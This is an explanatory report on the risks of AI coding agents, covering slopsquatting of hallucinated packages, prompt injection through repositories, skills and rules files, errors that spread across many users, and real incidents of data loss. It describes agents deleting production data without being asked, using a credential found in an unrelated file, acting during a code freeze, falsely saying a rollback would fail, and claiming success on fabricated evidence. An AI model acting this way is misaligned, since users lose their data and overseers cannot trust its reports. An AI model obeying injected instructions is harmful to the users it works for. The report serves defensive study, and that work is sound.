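|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

These figures come from version 4 of the paper and replace higher ones in earlier versions. Churilov had relied on old lists of package names and had counted import names like `cv2` as invented packages. Correcting such errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 figures have not been corrected in this way, so it's hard to tell whether commercial models have improved since then.

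The rates also depend on the questions. For questions taken from Stack Overflow, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% for questions written by a language model. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look too low. GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, which lowers its figure in the last column.

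Churilov says that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared, but he tested only one open model, the large DeepSeek V3.2. Smaller open models can still do much worse. Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the Python questions on several of them in *Harmless Yet Harmful*. Even with ordinary instructions, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B included a hallucinated package in 36% to 50% of its answers, depending on the question set. GPT-5's rate on one of those sets was 1.3%.

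Churilov tested single answers from models that couldn't query a registry, run the code or react to an error. He notes that lookups could eliminate hallucinations in an agent. His percentages therefore measure a model's recall and don't estimate how often agents install something bad.

### Who registers the names

The five models Churilov tested produced 2,282 different hallucinated names, and by 7 November 2026 people had registered 25 of them, or about 1%. One of those packages contained malware, and npm has since removed it. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third described it as a name reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the other 22, so the number of malicious registrations in about six months was between 1 and 23. Some of the 22 may be harmless, because defenders and researchers also register such names, as do people who need a name for a new package.

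Churilov was able to test whether publishing hallucinated names attracts registrations because his list of names that all five models invent was accidentally public from 30 April until November. In the main comparison, people had registered none of 87 names on the list and 2 of 101 similar names that had never been public. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because with groups this small the study could reliably detect only a rise from about 1% to 10.5% or more. The archive containing the list also had just 20 downloads, so few attackers can have seen it there.

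At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had once been used for malware, which the registries had removed. Thirteen were on npm, which has replaced them with harmless placeholders, and ten were on PyPI. Typosquatters have always chosen names that look almost right, and a model's near misses will sometimes match theirs, so the overlap doesn't show that attackers got the names from models.

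A wrong name can also lead to an existing package with an unrelated or unknown owner. Raj and Sahu built a tool that flags suspicious packages in a model's answers, and about half of the 179 names it flagged were already on PyPI. One name, `pil`, accounted for 36 of them all. They tested a small model, with many prompts designed to bring out bad names, and their tool judged packages largely by the number of maintainers and whether they linked to GitHub. An existing package that the tool flagged may be a squatted name or just an abandoned project, but pip would install it without warning.

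### Why averages understate the danger

A hallucinated package name can cause harm only if a model produces it, an attacker controls that name in the registry at that moment, and someone installs the package before the registry removes it. If these steps have probabilities *p*, *r* and *i*, with *r* and *i* each conditional on the earlier steps, the risk per answer from that name is *p* × *r* × *i*. The total risk per answer is roughly the sum of the risks from all such names, as long as each is small.

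Churilov's counts give a rough estimate of *p*. The 2,282 names appeared 6,363 times in 199,840 answers, an average of 2.8 times each, or 14 times per million answers. All five models produced 104 of these names, which appeared 26 times each on average, or 130 times per million answers. Those 104 names were less than 5% of the total but accounted for 2,699 mentions, or 42%.

Churilov didn't measure how long malicious packages stay up or how often people follow the advice, so these data include no value for *i*. The table assumes that half of the mentions lead to an installation and that the attacker has already registered the name (*r* = 1).

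| What the attacker registers | Mentions per million answers | Installations per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| One name of average frequency | 14 | 7 |
| One name of average frequency among the 104 | 130 | 65 |
| Forty such names | 5,200 | 2,600 |

An attacker who picks a name from the shared list does nine times better than one who picks at random. Multiplying the average rate at which models invent a name (*p*) by the average rate at which attackers register it (*r*) underestimates the risk, because it assumes that attackers ignore how common each name is. The average of *p* × *r* equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of *p* and *r*, which is large when attackers choose the most common names.

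The third row is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Four of the 104 names are under an npm prefix that only its owner can use. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on his earlier, longer list open to registration but did not say which, so those 41 may be the less common names. Fifty-four of the 104 differ from a registered package's name by one character, so some also look like typosquats.

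Even the 130 per million is an average over thousands of unrelated questions. A made-up name for a payment library will rarely appear in answers about image processing, but it could appear often in answers to developers building a checkout page. Churilov asked each model each question only once, so his data can't show how often repeating a question produces the same name. That matters more than the overall rate to an attacker who has chosen a popular subject.

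### What changes when an agent does the installing

If a package doesn't exist, the install fails, and the agent can search for the right package or write the code without one. This feedback removes the harmless inventions. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the install succeeds and the agent sees no error. A low rate of hallucinated packages in an agent's finished work is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the inventions most likely to remain are those that somebody has registered. A check that only confirms that a name is in the registry would miss them too.

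Park compared models alone with agents on web development tasks. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the rate of hallucinated package names, and Cursor reduced it further when it could search documentation and the web. But Park ran the agents by hand on only ten tasks, chosen because the models alone had invented the most names on them. Running those tasks again would probably have produced some improvement even without agents. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

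The effect is larger when agents fetch things other than packages. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what they call adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting, with GitHub repositories and skills (text files that give an agent standing instructions for a kind of task). A GitHub address includes the repository owner's name, but users tend to remember only the project. When someone types "clone librepods", the agent has to supply the owner, and if it guesses from memory, it may supply one that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that owner name and put a repository called "librepods" there.

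In tests by Spira and colleagues, models invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories. New projects are presumably the hardest for models to recall and, while they are trending, the ones people request most. The researchers then registered invented names and put instructions in the repositories for the agent to follow, so this attack works through prompt injection and doesn't need an install command.

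| Tool (model) | Runs that fetched the researchers' copy | Runs in which the whole attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Sonnet 4.5) | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor (GPT-5.2 Codex) | 7 of 20 | 20% |
| Cursor's command-line version (Grok Code) | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5), two versions | 10 of 20 in each | 20% and 35% |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (GPT-4.1) | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline (KAT-Coder-Pro V1) | 11 of 20 | 45% |
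| Windsurf (SWE-1.5) | 20 of 20 | 65% |

The researchers tested three general-purpose assistants, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, using invented skill names. The assistants fetched the planted skill in 80% to 100% of runs, and the whole attack worked in 40% to 100%.

These percentages set *r* to 1 because the researchers held the name in every run. Librepods, the case study for the attack on coding tools, was also a recent project with an obscure owner. The rates should be far lower for well-known projects or for users who paste the full address. But the experiment did show that an ordinary request could lead production tools to carry out attacker-controlled actions, which Churilov couldn't show by examining only single answers.

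### Files that push an agent towards bad names

Projects often copy skills and rules files from public collections. Rules files give an agent standing instructions for a whole project. Hsu and colleagues asked whether a skill could make an agent invent more package names without telling it to do anything suspicious. They used an automated search to rewrite an ordinary skill so that it encouraged imagination and thoroughness in general terms but named no package. They also made a disguised version that read more naturally.

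They tested these skills in three harnesses and measured how often the agent ran an install command for a package that PyPI doesn't have.

| Harness | Ordinary skill | Rewritten skill | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.3% | 90.8% | 38.1% |
| OpenCode | 1.1% | 60.3% | 28.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 82.3% | 42.5% |

Hsu and colleagues seem to have run these tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model that they used wherever they don't name another, so we probably can't infer much about Claude from the Claude Code row. But the effect isn't limited to old models. When GPT-5 ran without a harness, a skill tuned on Qwen raised the share of its answers with a hallucinated package from 1.3% to 29.3%.

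None of these installs could do harm by itself, because the packages did not exist and Hsu and colleagues registered none of the names. But the rewritten skill also helps an attacker by making invented names recur more often, so that an attacker could cover more of them with fewer registrations. Distinct names made up 73.7% of the model's inventions with the ordinary skill and 54.4% with the rewritten one. About 24% of the names also recurred in all four models they compared, up from none with the ordinary skill.

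Ordinary advice to be creative is less worrying than those results suggest. Hsu and colleagues found that adding a neutral phrase to a skill had a limited effect, and they reached the high rates only after a long search for wording that worked. In a blind test with ten computer science students, five said they would enable the rewritten skill, and all ten said they would enable the disguised one.

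An attacker who can get a file into a project can also simply name the package in it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tested this with a method called PackHallu. Their altered rules files led agents to replace a common package with a lookalike that the researchers had built, such as `numpy_hl` for `numpy`. They hosted the lookalikes on a private copy of PyPI and turned off the harnesses' approval prompts. Despite the paper's title, the model doesn't hallucinate here, since it uses a name that the file supplies. The attacker can therefore register the name in advance, without relying on the model to invent one or guessing what it would be.

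Across five open models in the OpenHands harness, agents imported the lookalike in 79% of the tasks where they would normally have used the real package. Among the tasks where the code had worked before the attack, it still ran and triggered the lookalike in 68%. The same method, tuned on one open model, also worked on newer commercial models, though unevenly. GPT-5.5 imported the lookalike in 98% of the tasks with pandas, a popular data package, but in only 39% of those with NumPy. The attack tended to succeed less often with more popular packages, perhaps because the models' training data includes so many correct uses of them.

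Most of those tasks asked for a single new file. When agents had to change several files in an existing project, the rate fell to 19% (8 of 43 tasks). Wang, Jiang and colleagues think the surrounding code dilutes the effect of the planted text. The sample is small, but the 19% is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 79%, because these tasks are closer to everyday work.

Their most detailed test of a commercial agent ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 87 NumPy tasks, and the attack succeeded in 27. In 3 of those 27, the model identified the planted text as an attack but followed it anyway. In 16 other tasks it identified the attack and refused, and in 11 it used NumPy without mentioning the planted text. In the remaining 33, the agent first wrote code that imported the lookalike, but the import failed because the package wasn't installed. The agent then went back to NumPy without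 trying to install it. If the agent had run `pip install` after every such error, the attack would have succeeded in up to 60 of the 87 tasks.

### Was the npm flood of August 2026 slopsquatting?

In early August 2026, somebody published about 800 malicious packages on npm within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls the campaign slopsquatting in its title, but its text describes the names as apparently slopsquatted "or randomly generated". The Hacker News (2026) attributes the same wording to Paul McCarty, a researcher at OpenSourceMalware. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) describes what appears to be the same campaign as typosquatting, with names that resemble well-known packages.

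Sonatype, the security company that named the campaign, describes a more mechanical process in *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*: the attacker seems to have partly automated the creation of accounts and packages, and built names by combining recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counts 789 different packages, slightly varied and spread over many disposable accounts. A program that joins words from a list would produce names like these, and so would a language model asked to make up hundreds of them. Slopsquatting depends on a coding model recommending the names to someone, and neither explanation would imply that this happens.

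To show that the flood was slopsquatting, someone would have to find the package names in models' answers to ordinary questions, preferably answers from before the packages appeared. Churilov's data come close to such a test. The models in his study made up 536 npm names in April, and by November someone had registered only three of them, one with malware, so at most a handful of the flood's names can have been among the 536. On present evidence, calling the flood slopsquatting is a guess, though the data don't rule it out, because his questions may not have covered the flood's subjects.

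The accounts also differ on when the malware runs. OpenSourceMalware found no install script and says the infection starts when a program loads the package, as the package's instructions tell developers to do. Socket says the packages run during installation or import. If OpenSourceMalware is right, blocking install scripts would not have stopped those packages, and an agent that tested its code right after the install would have started the malware.

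## Why can one error spread to many systems quickly?

An error can spread within a single task because the agent's later steps build on it. It can appear in many projects at once because their agents run on the same model or their developers copy files from each other. It can reach many machines through a package registry because package managers install a bad release wherever a project's version rules allow it. These routes differ a lot in speed, and the last is much older than coding agents.

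### Errors within one task

The simplest model of a long task assumes that each step goes wrong independently with probability *e*, and that any error ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the longest task that an AI model can finish with probability *s*, which is ln *s* ÷ ln(1 − *e*) steps. For an even chance of success, an error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps, and a rate of 0.1% allows about 690.

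Sinha and colleagues use the mathematical model only as an illustration, because it assumes that an AI model's error rate never changes and that the AI model never corrects itself. They tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. Models received a list of words with a number for each, then kept a running total of the numbers as the words came up one by one. They edited the history so that a chosen share of a model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even very large ones. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

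That is good news for agents that run on reasoning models, but it is probably not a full solution. In the experiment, the earlier mistakes were only text in the conversation. A coding agent also leaves mistakes on the disk, such as a wrong file or package, and they stay there however carefully it reasons about the next step.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs on command-line tasks by seven models from 2025, each in three harnesses. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them against the full record. The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. By step 7, half of them had made the error that decided the outcome, and by about step 12, half had reached a point after which the agent never got back on course. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

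In one run, GPT-5 tried to change into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed without printing an error, and GPT-5 then built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

However, agents can recover from errors. They did so at least once in 71% of the 610 successful runs. If every error had ruined its run, the overall success rate would have been about 10% instead of 34%. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in time in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

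So (1 − *e*)ⁿ is too pessimistic about agents that check their work, and it doesn't show how much depends on when an error becomes visible. It also treats errors as isolated. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts 6,257 wrong steps in 829 failed terminal runs, or 7.5 per run, and 737 in 259 failed runs on code repositories, or 2.8 per run. Many of these wrong steps presumably follow from earlier ones.

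An agent may fail to act on evidence of an error even when it has that evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one.

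These figures are tentative because a language model assigned all the labels without a human check, and most of the tasks were questions to answer rather than software to change. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. Still, the result suggests why starting again from a saved state often isn't enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restart would have repeated it.

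A person who reads only the agent's last message may not learn of the failure. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. The original error is also hard to find afterwards. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a diagnosis tool that found the deciding error in 54% to 57% of cases when the error was near the middle of a run, but in only 19% to 26% when it was in the first fifth. When the tool was wrong, it usually pointed to a step after the error.

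### Upgrades that look finished

Package upgrades are a good test of hidden errors, because the agent can install the new version, see the old tests pass and still leave the program broken. *Update from Hell* presents DepBench, a benchmark of 203 such upgrades. The tasks come from merged pull requests that an update bot opened and people had to finish by changing the code.

The researchers checked each task in four states. The old project had to pass its tests. After the upgrade, it had to fail the updated tests, then pass them once the developer's repair was added. With the repair but not the upgrade, it had to fail the updated tests. These checks tie the failure to the upgrade rather than to an unrelated change. The agent then received the old project and had an hour to upgrade one dependency, without seeing the repair or the updated tests.

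The best of ten combinations of model and harness, Copilot's command-line tool with GPT-5.5, solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). Codex with the same model solved 99. All ten combinations failed the same 65 tasks. Newer models might do better, such as GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers used only to settle disagreements about why agents had failed. Every task is an upgrade that the bot couldn't complete alone, so these failure rates don't apply to routine updates.

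The most common problem was incomplete migration, found in 36.5% of the 1,262 failed runs. In one task, a new version of a GitLab client changed its identifiers to a wider type of integer. Codex and Copilot, both running GPT-5.5, updated the code that calls GitLab but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back. In another task, the new version of a database query engine raised an error when a sum became too large. Both agents added code to preserve the old behaviour, as a cautious programmer might have done, but the updated tests required the error.

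With GPT-5.5, the agents ran tests or a build in 161 to 193 of the 203 tasks, depending on the harness, but the project's existing tests didn't cover everything that had changed. Instructions to read the migration notes, search for every affected use and check the result raised Copilot's score from 100 to 115 and Codex's from 99 to 105, though the gain for Codex is small enough to be chance.

### One wrong answer for many users

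Suppose 1,000 developers each ask an agent for a package, and each has a 3% chance of getting a bad one. On average, 30 of them get a bad package, but this average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If *N* is the number of users, *e* is each user's chance of an error, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two users' errors, the variance of the total is *N* × *e* × (1 − *e*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

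| How the errors are related | Average number of users affected | Standard deviation | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered (*ρ* = 0) | 30 | 5 | Nearly always between 20 and 40 |
| Slightly related (*ρ* = 0.1) | 30 | 54 | Usually fewer than 30, occasionally well over 100 |
| Fully shared (*ρ* = 1) | 30 | 171 | Nobody in 97% of cases, all 1,000 in 3% |

A shared error sends 1,000 users to the same package, so an attacker needs to own only that package to reach them all. Scattered errors could send 30 users to 30 different packages, and the attacker would have to own all 30 to reach everyone. The attacker also doesn't have to wait for a rare error to occur, because slopsquatting starts with questioning the model until it gives a bad answer. But a shared error is easier to fix, because one report can identify the problem for everybody.

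Economists and computer scientists call this kind of dependence monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared decision rule can look best to each user, yet make them fail together and leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Switching to another company's model may give little protection, because different models can make the same errors. Churilov tested five models and found 104 package names that all five invented. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But forecasting is very different from choosing packages, and the paper's method produces some of that correlation. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and since the outcome is the same for every model, the errors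 would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independence looks like. The DepBench results illustrate this. If the ten combinations had failed independently at their observed rates, all ten would have failed on about 2 of the 203 tasks, but they all failed on 65. This gap is weaker evidence of correlated errors than it seems, because some upgrades are harder than others, and a baseline that allowed for this would predict many more shared failures. Two agents can also fail the same task through different mistakes. In the GitLab client and query engine examples, two harnesses with one model made the *same* mistake, which is closer to the worry about monoculture, though the researchers selected these examples as illustrations.

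### How one invented name reached 237 repositories

Copying can spread an error even among users whose models would never have made it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, traced one such error to its origin. Eriksen was searching public code for `npx` commands that name packages nobody had published. The `npx` tool comes with npm and runs a package's program, downloading the package first if necessary.

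One name, react-codeshift, kept coming up. It sounds real because it combines the names of two existing tools for rewriting old code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single commit on 17 October 2025 in the wshobson/agents repository. The commit added 47 skills that a language model had written, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`, with believable options after the name.

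By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained the command. About 100 were forks (complete copies of a repository) that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Somebody had translated it into Japanese, and another copy used a different tool to run the same nonexistent package.

Eriksen published an empty package under the name react-codeshift. It got about 74 downloads that day, which is normal, because security scanners and copies of the registry fetch every new release. Such downloads usually stop after a day, but react-codeshift got 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen concludes that these came from agents following the skill. This is a reasonable guess, since the skill was written for agents, but npm's download counts don't identify who ran the command. A few developers,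 automated builds or curious researchers could also explain these 12 downloads.

The number of repositories probably also exaggerates the spread, because forking copies every file, including those the new owner never opens, and Eriksen found no major projects among the copies. The original repository is popular, though. *React Modernization*, a page in skills.sh's public index of skills, lists 36,800 stars for the repository and 8,800 installations of one of the two affected skills. The index first recorded that skill on 20 January, after Eriksen had registered the name, and the page doesn't show whether the skill still contained the bad command.

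Human mistakes have spread further. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports that 128 packages were downloaded 121,539 times in seven months. He and his colleagues had registered the packages because documentation or scripts named them by mistake. Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. One was openapi-generator-cli, which people use instead of the full name, `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`. It was downloaded 3,994 times in the last week of the count, or about 570 times a day, compared with 2.4 a day for react-codeshift. These data don't separate people from agents or automated builds either, but people can confuse a command with a package that has a longer name without using a language model.

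### From one release to many machines

A bad release of a package can spread to projects that already use the package without anyone choosing the new version. In a JavaScript manifest, an entry such as `^2.7.0` accepts any version from 2.7.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. Suppose a web framework lists a small package this way, and a shop's website depends on the framework. Someone publishes a malicious version 2.7.1 of the package, and ten minutes later the shop's CI server rebuilds the site without a lockfile. npm installs version 2.7.1, although nobody at the shop or the framework has changed any code.

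A lockfile would have kept the server on the old version if the server installed exactly what the file listed. But an update bot might then open a pull request to move the project to 2.7.1. The CI server would install 2.7.1 to test the pull request, so the new version's code could run before anybody decided whether to merge.

If a bad version is installed *r* times a day and someone detects and removes it after *T* days, the exposure, or total number of installations, is *r* × *T*. If the rate changes, the exposure is the area under the curve of daily installations over those *T* days. The table applies this to Eriksen's two packages, as if they had been malicious, and to an invented release with 50,000 installations a day.

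| Package | Installations per day | After 1 hour | After 8 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| react-codeshift | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 17 |
| openapi-generator-cli | 570 | 24 | 190 | 3,994 |
| Invented popular release | 50,000 | 2,083 | 16,667 | 350,000 |

Within an hour, the popular release reaches over a hundred times as many installations as react-codeshift would in a week. Fast detection therefore matters most for packages that many projects already trust. These figures count downloads rather than machines, and a CI server may download the same package many times a day. The relevant rate also includes only installations that would accept the new version. Lockfiles lower that rate, and so do cooldowns, which stop projects from installing a version until it has been public for a set time.

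If agents double the number of installations and detection takes just as long, exposure doubles. Agents also add new packages, which no lockfile restricts yet. Their effect on detection time is less clear. Fewer people may notice something odd during an installation, but earlier installations also give automated scanners and victims more chances to find the problem. Eriksen's figures don't show which effect is larger, because his packages were harmless and there was nothing to detect.

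### Is the spread instant?

The name react-codeshift took 89 days to reach 237 repositories, and after that it produced only a few downloads a day. Errors within one task can become established in a few steps, but they stay on one machine unless the agent publishes or deploys its work. A bad release can reach thousands of machines in an hour, but only if they are already set up to fetch it.

Package managers and update bots were installing software and changing systems automatically before AI agents arrived, and companies have spent years making changes spread faster. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), Fleetshift, an automated system older than the company's coding agent, has produced around half of Spotify's pull requests since mid-2024. Splunk's *Beyond the Music* says the system cut the time to upgrade an internal framework across Spotify from 200 days to less than seven.

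A system that can upgrade every service in a week can spread a faulty upgrade just as quickly. *Update from Hell* cites a Spotify post from September 2026 about an automated dependency upgrade that passed the company's safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users. The paper doesn't attribute the upgrade to an agent, so the case is evidence about automation in general.

Agents seem to increase the variety of changes that can spread through the same channels. A conventional update bot changes version numbers, and a scripted system such as Fleetshift works best on simple, repeated edits. Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK*, a customer story that is also an advertisement, says that agents now make changes across the company that were too complex to script, and that hundreds of engineers can start them from a chat program. Agents' changes are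 also harder to check, because a faulty script tends to produce the same fault everywhere, while an agent may do the job properly in one repository and miss a function in the next.

Fixes can spread through these channels too. When Eriksen registered react-codeshift, he made all 237 copies of the command safe at once, including those whose owners had never heard of the problem. Editing the original file would have been slower, because a fork keeps its old copy until its owner adopts the change. Tessl's security audit of the original skill lists downloads from the genuine react-codemod project, so somebody has probably corrected the file. But if an attacker had registered the name first, neither fix would have undone the theft of an access token from a machine that had already run the package.

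## How do agents damage working systems when no attacker is involved?

A coding agent can destroy data with genuine software, a valid credential and a command that works as documented. In the two most detailed cases from 2026, an agent hit an obstacle while working on a test copy of a system, and its workaround reached the live data.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of how it lost its production database (the live one that customers depend on) in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Crane describes these steps:

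1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a disk that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program's requests. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, but it also allowed deletions.
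4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's API, the interface through which programs control its service, accepted the token and didn't ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data, and its backups went with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

It is still unclear how an attempt to repair staging affected production. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would be limited to staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. They may have shared it, or the agent may have used the wrong identifier, but neither Crane nor Railway says which.

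Railway confirms the main facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, so if Crane had deleted the volume there by mistake, he could have restored it. The older API route that the agent used deleted volumes at once.

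Reports differ on the date, the length of the outage and how much data PocketOS lost. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, which is also the date in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026). Crane's post describes that Saturday morning and places the deletion "yesterday", so he wrote it on the Saturday.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, as does an AI-generated summary on the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* page. The figure probably comes from Crane's remark that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps, so PocketOS was fully down for less time than that. No account gives the hour it came back.

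Restoring all the data took longer. Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, mentions a three-day shutdown in its headline, but its text says Railway restored everything on the evening of Sunday 26 April, about two days after the deletion. Computing also reports two days. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says the restoration took less than an hour, but it counts only from when Railway's chief executive stepped in.

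PocketOS seems to have recovered all its data. Abdelwahab says it did, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane announcing the recovery. According to Ta Nea, the data came from emergency backups that Railway keeps for its own use. The "significant data loss" in the OECD summary refers to the weekend before the recovery, when three months of reservations and new customers were missing. That weekend, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the Saturday helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

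### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a working project, software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer had given Claude Code 11 repair jobs. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

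The project's script for building the mirror couldn't refresh an existing one in place, so Claude Code wrote its own cleanup script. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to a folder elsewhere on the computer. These junctions pointed to the developer's live files.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the script had a safeguard, but it protected the junctions themselves and not the folders beneath them. This is an easy mistake to make, because a folder inside a junction is an ordinary folder, so a script that only checks whether each folder is itself a junction will delete it. The script would have been safe if it had stopped at the junction or determined each file's real location.

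The script removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 of them belonged to the old mirror and were due for deletion anyway, but the other 48,218 were live.

The script also deleted most of the hidden folder inside the project where Git stores the contents of earlier versions. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of filenames, but it could not restore any of the files. The script could not have reached a copy on GitHub, but the developer admitted to not using GitHub properly.

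### Earlier and smaller losses

The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was trying out Replit, a platform that hosts applications and has an agent that builds them. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system, but the freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands.

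The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and got the data back, as the engineer Vanlightly recounts on his blog. Replit's chief executive said the agent had been working in development when it deleted production data, and that the company was now automatically separating development from production.

Agents can also destroy work that isn't software. In October 2026, the makers of the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's claim that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted it. The backup had also failed, so the producers had to cut the season again from the raw footage.

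In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, he found a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

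### What the cases have in common

In both the PocketOS and Claude Code cases, the agent met an obstacle, improvised a workaround, had permissions that reached live data, and ran a command that the user couldn't undo. Neither user had a recent backup elsewhere. The other cases fit this pattern less well.

| Case | Obstacle | Workaround | Access to live data | Could the user undo it? | Separate copy |
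|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Credential mismatch | Delete a volume | Token from an unrelated file | No | Three months old; Railway held a recent one |
| Claude Code | Mirror script couldn't refresh in place | New cleanup script | The user's own files, through junctions | No | None reported |
| Replit | Empty query results, according to the agent | Unclear | Production database open to the development agent | Yes, by rollback | The data behind the rollback |
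| *The Challenge* | None reported | None reported | Production server | No | Backup failed; raw footage survived |
| Baude | None reported | None reported | His own files | Yes, through Dropbox | Dropbox |

Only the Claude Code case has every step. The PocketOS case lacks the last one because a recent backup existed, although Crane didn't know about it for two days. Baude's case shows that an agent can destroy files during a dull task even when it meets no obstacle.

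Every row necessarily includes access to live data, since an agent can't delete something it can't reach. The backup column is more informative. Lemkin and Baude each had a usable copy and soon recovered, while the developer who kept the history inside the project apparently lost it.

The sequence is also drawn from cases that ended badly. Agents routinely meet obstacles and improvise, usually without harm, as the successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' study show. We can't tell from these failures how often improvisation leads to a loss, or which warning sign best predicts one.

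### What an agent's apology can tell us

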